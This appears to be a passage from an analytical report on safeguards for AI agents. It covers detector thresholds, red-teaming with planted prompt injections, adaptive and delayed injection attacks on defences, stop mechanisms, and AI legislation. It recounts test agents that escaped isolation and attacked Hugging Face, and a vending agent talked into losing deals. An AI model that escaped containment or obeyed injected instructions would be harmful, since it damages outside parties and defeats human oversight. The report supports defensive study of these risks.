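The bank had set its threshold at a score of 8.0, where it flagged 1% of normal payments and caught 90% of bad ones. The hospital decides that it can accept false alarms on 2% of correct orders. By the conformal formula, an order with k calibration scores at least as high as its own has a p-value of (k + 1)/1,981. This is at most 2% when k is 38 or less. The new threshold is therefore the 39th-highest score among the 1,980 correct orders from the first half, which turns out to be 11.4, and the detector flags any order that scores higher. The second half gives these results:

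| | Bank's threshold (8.0) | Hospital's threshold (11.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct orders flagged | 297 of 1,980 (15%) | 44 of 1,980 (2.2%) |
| Wrong orders caught | 15 of 20 (75%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| Alarms per day | 62 | 11 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 4.8% | 20% |

Recalibration makes the workload manageable but lets four more wrong orders through. It changes the detector's alarm threshold but not how it ranks orders, so the hospital needs better signals, such as the patient's weight and kidney function, to catch more errors without more alarms. It also needs to test the detector on more wrong orders, because catching 11 out of 20 is compatible with a true detection rate from 32% to 77%.

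The overall false-alarm rate can hide a high rate on one ward. If the children's ward accounts for 200 of the correct orders and 20 of the 44 false alarms, its rate is 10%, compared with 1.3% in the rest of the hospital. Children's doses are unusual by adult standards, so the ward should have its own threshold or detector.

The fourth step is to attack the system with local material. Testers should plant injections in the kinds of document the agent will read, including referral letters and laboratory reports, and aim them at doses and diagnoses. They should revise the attacks in response to what the agent does. They should also test the model in the configuration the hospital will use, because small technical changes can alter the result. Storing the undefended Qwen model's weights in a more compact format reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's static attack from 26.9% to 11.2%, a drop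 that reflects the fragility of that attack more than the model's security.

The detector also needs harmless documents from the hospital's own files. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) uses separate tests for jailbreaks, ordinary injections, and injections mixed with harmless text that sounds like an attack. The hospital could use separate results to see which kind of document the detector handles poorly. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) keeps one threshold fixed across several such collections and measures how confident the detector is when it misses an attack. Confident misses are the most dangerous for a hospital that sends a pharmacist only the orders with borderline scores, because she would never see the orders behind those misses.

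The last step is to decide, using criteria that the hospital wrote down before the silent run. It might refuse to deploy the system if any of these is true:

- The detector catches fewer than 70% of seriously wrong orders when limited to 12 alarms a day.
- A listed failure has no signal or no safe state.
- An urgent order would wait longer than its limit on any shift.
- The upper end of the confidence interval for local attacks exceeds what the pharmacists can catch.
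- The supplier won't release the scores that the hospital needs for its own tests.

In the example, the detector fails the first criterion with a rate of 55%. Its true rate might still be above 70%, so the hospital could extend the silent run to find out, while pharmacists continue to check every order. If the system later passes, its approval should lapse whenever the agent, the patients or the hospital's procedures change substantially.

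## Why the safeguards trail the systems they protect

If a hospital spends a month testing an agent, the supplier may have replaced the underlying model by the time the agent passes. Safeguard research has the same problem over a longer period. The lag is easiest to measure for prompt injection, because attackers and defenders both publish their results.

### One cycle of attack and defence

Chen and colleagues published the Meta-SecAlign defense in July 2025. Adaptive attacks from two groups defeated it about three months later, in October 2025. Nasr and colleagues used an automated search, and RL-Hammer used reinforcement learning. The next defense, SecPO, appeared in October 2026, twelve months after those attacks.

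In between, *LocalAlign* (May 2026) proposed another way to train against injections and compared it with Meta-SecAlign. SecPO's researchers class it with the earlier methods that don't train on strong adaptive attacks. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (September 2026) reported a different weakness in Meta-SecAlign. Its 70-billion-parameter model blocked every injection meant to take effect at once, but 11.8% of delayed injections, which take effect in a later exchange, still succeeded. By then the planted instruction is part of the conversation history, so it no longer reaches the model through the channel marked as untrusted. SecPO relies on the same marking and therefore needs its own test against delayed injections.

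SecPO's training uses a search method that other researchers had published before Meta-SecAlign, so the defenders did not spend the twelve months waiting for a stronger attack to train on. The new parts were a way to run the search fast enough to use in training and a loss function that made better use of the attacks it found.

Publication dates may exaggerate the lag, since large developers can fix a known weakness much faster. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, citing a method of bypassing the models' safeguards. Perez (2026) reports in *The Law of Stop* that Anthropic trained a classifier to block the method and restored the public model, Fable 5, worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order. But blocking one known method is much easier than withstanding an attacker who can look for others. SecPO is meant to withstand such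 attackers, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may defeat it too.

### What agents gained in the same months

In June 2025, Anthropic reported an experiment in which its model Claude ran a vending machine in the company's office. Gardhouse and colleagues recount that Claude lost money by selling metal cubes below cost and giving steep discounts to employees who asked. By December, newer models and better oversight tools had improved the results considerably in Anthropic's offices. But people at the *Wall Street Journal* could still talk the same system into bad deals, and it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console.

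Agents also gained more access to people's computers. Chen and colleagues cite two announcements by Anthropic in 2026. The company made its Chrome browser agent generally available, and it made auto mode, in which its coding agent asks for permission less often, the default on three paid plans.

Rabanser and colleagues compared progress in accuracy and reliability over 24 months of model releases. Accuracy rose, but the overall reliability score barely changed. That score averages robustness, consistency and the agent's ability to predict its own failures. Reliability can stay low while accuracy rises partly because of how consistency is measured. For one part of that measure, the researchers run each task several times and score it (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, so the score falls as p rises from 0 to 0.5.

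Suppose two agents each succeed in 60% of runs. One always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest, so it scores 1. The other succeeds 60% of the time on every task, so it scores (1.2 − 1)², or 0.04. A bank could give the first agent only the tasks it can do, but it would have to check everything the second one did.

Models from all the major developers had similar reliability, which suggests that the problem is not specific to one company. However, the study covers only two benchmarks and no attacks. Accuracy, reliability and attack success have no common unit, so nobody can state the lag as a single number.

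### What research and practice cover

Hossain and colleagues surveyed 85 papers on agent security from 2023 to 2025. They found no approach that directly addressed detecting anomalies at the execution level, meaning in the actions an agent carries out. The closest was one paper on monitoring how agents use tools. Attack papers outnumbered defence papers by 47 to 12.

The reviewers searched six databases for papers that used terms for both agents and security, leaving out topics such as game-playing agents. They screened 743 records. One reviewer classified most of the papers, and a second independently classified 15 of them. The two agreed on the type of vulnerability 94% of the time.

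The search may have missed relevant work, because the databases may not have fully indexed papers from late 2024 onwards. The ratio also depends on what counts as a defence. Elsewhere the survey counts 17 defence papers by including five that reduce harm without detecting attacks, which makes the ratio 2.8 to 1.

The survey's finding about execution-level detection is already out of date, because the detectors by Zavrak, Dubey, Advani, and Liu and colleagues all appeared in 2026, after its cut-off. The research gap is closing, but there is still little evidence from working businesses.

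There is less evidence about what organisations do in practice. The AI Agent Index, which Gardhouse and colleagues cite, documents the technical and safety features of agents already in use. Such an index can show whether a developer describes a safeguard, but not whether it works.

Kiteworks surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals and found that 79% of their organisations had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*. The company had forecast 60%. Kiteworks sells data-security software, so it benefits commercially from such findings, and the 79% may include organisations that have a switch but have never tested it.

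### The attacker needs only one success

An attacker can fail hundreds of times and still succeed, so a defender has to stop every attempt. This also makes attacks easier to publish, since one success proves a weakness exists. Hossain and colleagues add that many attacks require only access to a model, while testing a defence requires a complete agent with tools and an environment. They also think researchers get more credit for a new attack than for a small improvement to a defence.

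Combining safeguards reduces the attacker's advantage. A thief who gets past the bank agent's training still has to get past the detector and the payment limit. Defenders may also have better tools. Chen and colleagues found that recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models refused to help build automated attacks. If criminals had only weaker models, authorised defenders could train their agents against stronger attacks than criminals could produce. For now this advantage is limited, because models from three Chinese developers still helped.

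The asymmetry between attackers and defenders can't explain slow progress where there is no attacker. Nobody attacked the agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested, yet the agents' reliability still barely improved.

### Few records of serious failures

Developers need examples of failures to test a detector on, but public records contain few serious ones involving agents. Perez analysed 1,213 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported AI harms. Only 120 involved a system that pursued a goal over several steps with little supervision. Of these, 81 caused or nearly caused physical harm, which leaves at most 39 that could resemble a bank agent's failures.

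A program can generate prompt injection attacks, however, so a scarcity of examples is a poor explanation for slow progress against them. Chen and colleagues generated their training samples this way and released them. Ordinary mistakes are not scarce either, since the runs in *ReflectPO* were full of them.

The main shortage is of labelled records of harmful failures in real use. Companies that run agents presumably have more of these than the public database does, but they have little reason to publish evidence of their own mistakes. Records of near misses would also be useful, but Perez points out that a stop that quietly prevents harm is unlikely to be reported.

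### Updates that make old tests obsolete

The main SecPO results are for Qwen3.6-27B, which Alibaba released in April 2026. By October, the researchers were also releasing a defended version of its successor, Qwen3.8-27B. An attack success rate measured on the older model may not hold for the newer one. The EU's AI Act has a similar problem. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that it tacitly assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable over time.

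This evidence shows that updates make retesting necessary, but not that they cause much of the lag. Repeating a test takes far less work than designing it. The SecPO researchers could reuse their recorded attacks to train a second model, and rerunning their less demanding search on a new version takes few resources.

Retesting takes much more work in a hospital, where pharmacists may have to check thousands of orders again. Frequent updates are therefore likely to delay safeguards that depend on human judgement more than those a program can test.

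### Who pays and who is harmed

A safeguard slows the buyer's agent and causes some tasks to fail. Hossain and colleagues note that checking every action against a policy delays the agent, and that waiting for human approval slows long tasks. Buyers have less reason to accept these drawbacks if most of the harm a safeguard would prevent falls on others.

In the earlier example, the bank's defence paid for itself if a successful theft cost more than about €11,700. Suppose the bank bears only a quarter of each loss and its customers bear the rest. The bank then saves money only if a theft costs more than about €46,700. Between those two figures, the defence would save the bank and its customers money overall, but the bank itself would lose money by buying it.

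The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 harmed an outside company. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. The agents found a way to communicate and reached the open internet, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing its source, and Perez reports that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards for the test, so the incident is weak evidence about its commercial products. But it does show that a leading developer failed to contain its agents in a test that depended on containment.

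In other cases, such as those of Replit's assistant and Operator, the harm fell on the people who had chosen to use the software. Knight Capital had no working stop even though it was risking its own money, so the prospect of losing its own money is evidently not enough to make a company prepare for a failure.

### Whether authority or technology is missing

Perez examined whether harmful AI systems keep running because nobody has the technology to stop them or because nobody has the authority. In 972 of the 1,213 incidents (80%), nobody stopped the system. A stop was available but unused in 340 of these. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 cases and technology in 126. Authority was missing in 80% of the 632 cases, but in only 52% of all 972 unstopped incidents.

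The pattern differs for systems that act on their own. The table groups the incidents by how independently the system acted. Its first two rows are calculated from Perez's percentages and totals.

| | Systems that only return an output | Systems that assist a human decision | Systems that act on their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone or something stopped the system | 155 | 48 | 38 |
| A stop was available but nobody used it | 190 | 103 | 47 |
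| Authority was missing | 467 | 34 | 5 |
| Technology was missing | 71 | 25 | 30 |
| Total | 883 | 210 | 120 |

Among systems that acted on their own, missing technology was six times as common as missing authority. The largest group, however, was the 47 incidents in which a stop was available but nobody used it. These figures support building better ways to stop agents, and preparing people to use them, more than creating new legal powers. They are a limited guide to the bank and hospital agents because only six of the 30 cases of missing technology involved software agents. Most of the others involved vehicles and robots.

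The results depend on how Perez selected and classified the incidents. The database contained 1,480 incidents in May 2026. Perez used 80 to develop the classification rules, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify the other 1,400 independently. Perez left 187 of these out of the analysis because AI was incidental to the harm.

The two models' labels matched in about 80% of the incidents for what had stopped the system, but in only about 60% for whether a stop was feasible. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.32 for feasibility. Perez settled the disagreements using rules written in advance but informed by a preview of disagreements in 200 incidents. Perez also checked 24 cases where the labels matched, chosen for their difficulty, and changed five. The models classified how independently a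 system acted less reliably than what stopped it, so the columns of the table are also uncertain.

The database probably makes stops look rarer than they are. It records harms and some near misses, so a system that someone stopped in time may never appear. Withdrawing a product after the harm was complete also doesn't count as a stop.

The split between legal and technical gaps depends partly on one classification rule. Perez counted harms from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as legal gaps, but also recorded that reliable screening of such content isn't technically feasible. Giving more weight to that limit would move many of the 506 cases to the technical category. The rule should matter less for systems that act on their own, because most of their incidents involved physical harm.

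### Slow laws and standards

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before agents were in wide use, and it entered into force in August 2024. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the duties for high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Even the earlier date is more than six and a half years after the proposal.

Few other rules require a way to stop an AI system. Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI from several countries and found that only seven had a binding requirement to provide or carry out a stop. The survey leaves out industry-specific rules, such as those for vehicles, so it understates what the law requires of the taxi.

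As of 4 October 2026, the US Congress had not passed a law on stopping AI systems. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the House on 23 July, would require developers above certain size thresholds to be able to shut their systems down. It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so after specified incidents. The bill went to a House subcommittee.

The Stop Rogue AI Act followed on 15 September and would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop standards for controlling agents. ITPro reports that the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track an AI Emergency Button Act on 16 September. Republican Tom Kean Jr introduced a separate House bill with the same name on 24 September.

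Governments can sometimes act quickly even when legislation is slow. Officials used existing export-control powers, which let them issue the order to Anthropic three days after the public release of Fable 5. But those powers were poorly suited to the purpose. The order applied only to foreign nationals, and Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

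Faster legislation also would not solve the technical problem of stopping an agent completely. Perez lists six places where someone can halt a running agent, including the model, the connections to its tools and the server that runs its program. Different companies often control these places, and stopping the agent in one can leave its work running in another. None of the 40 documents provides for a halt in several places at once.
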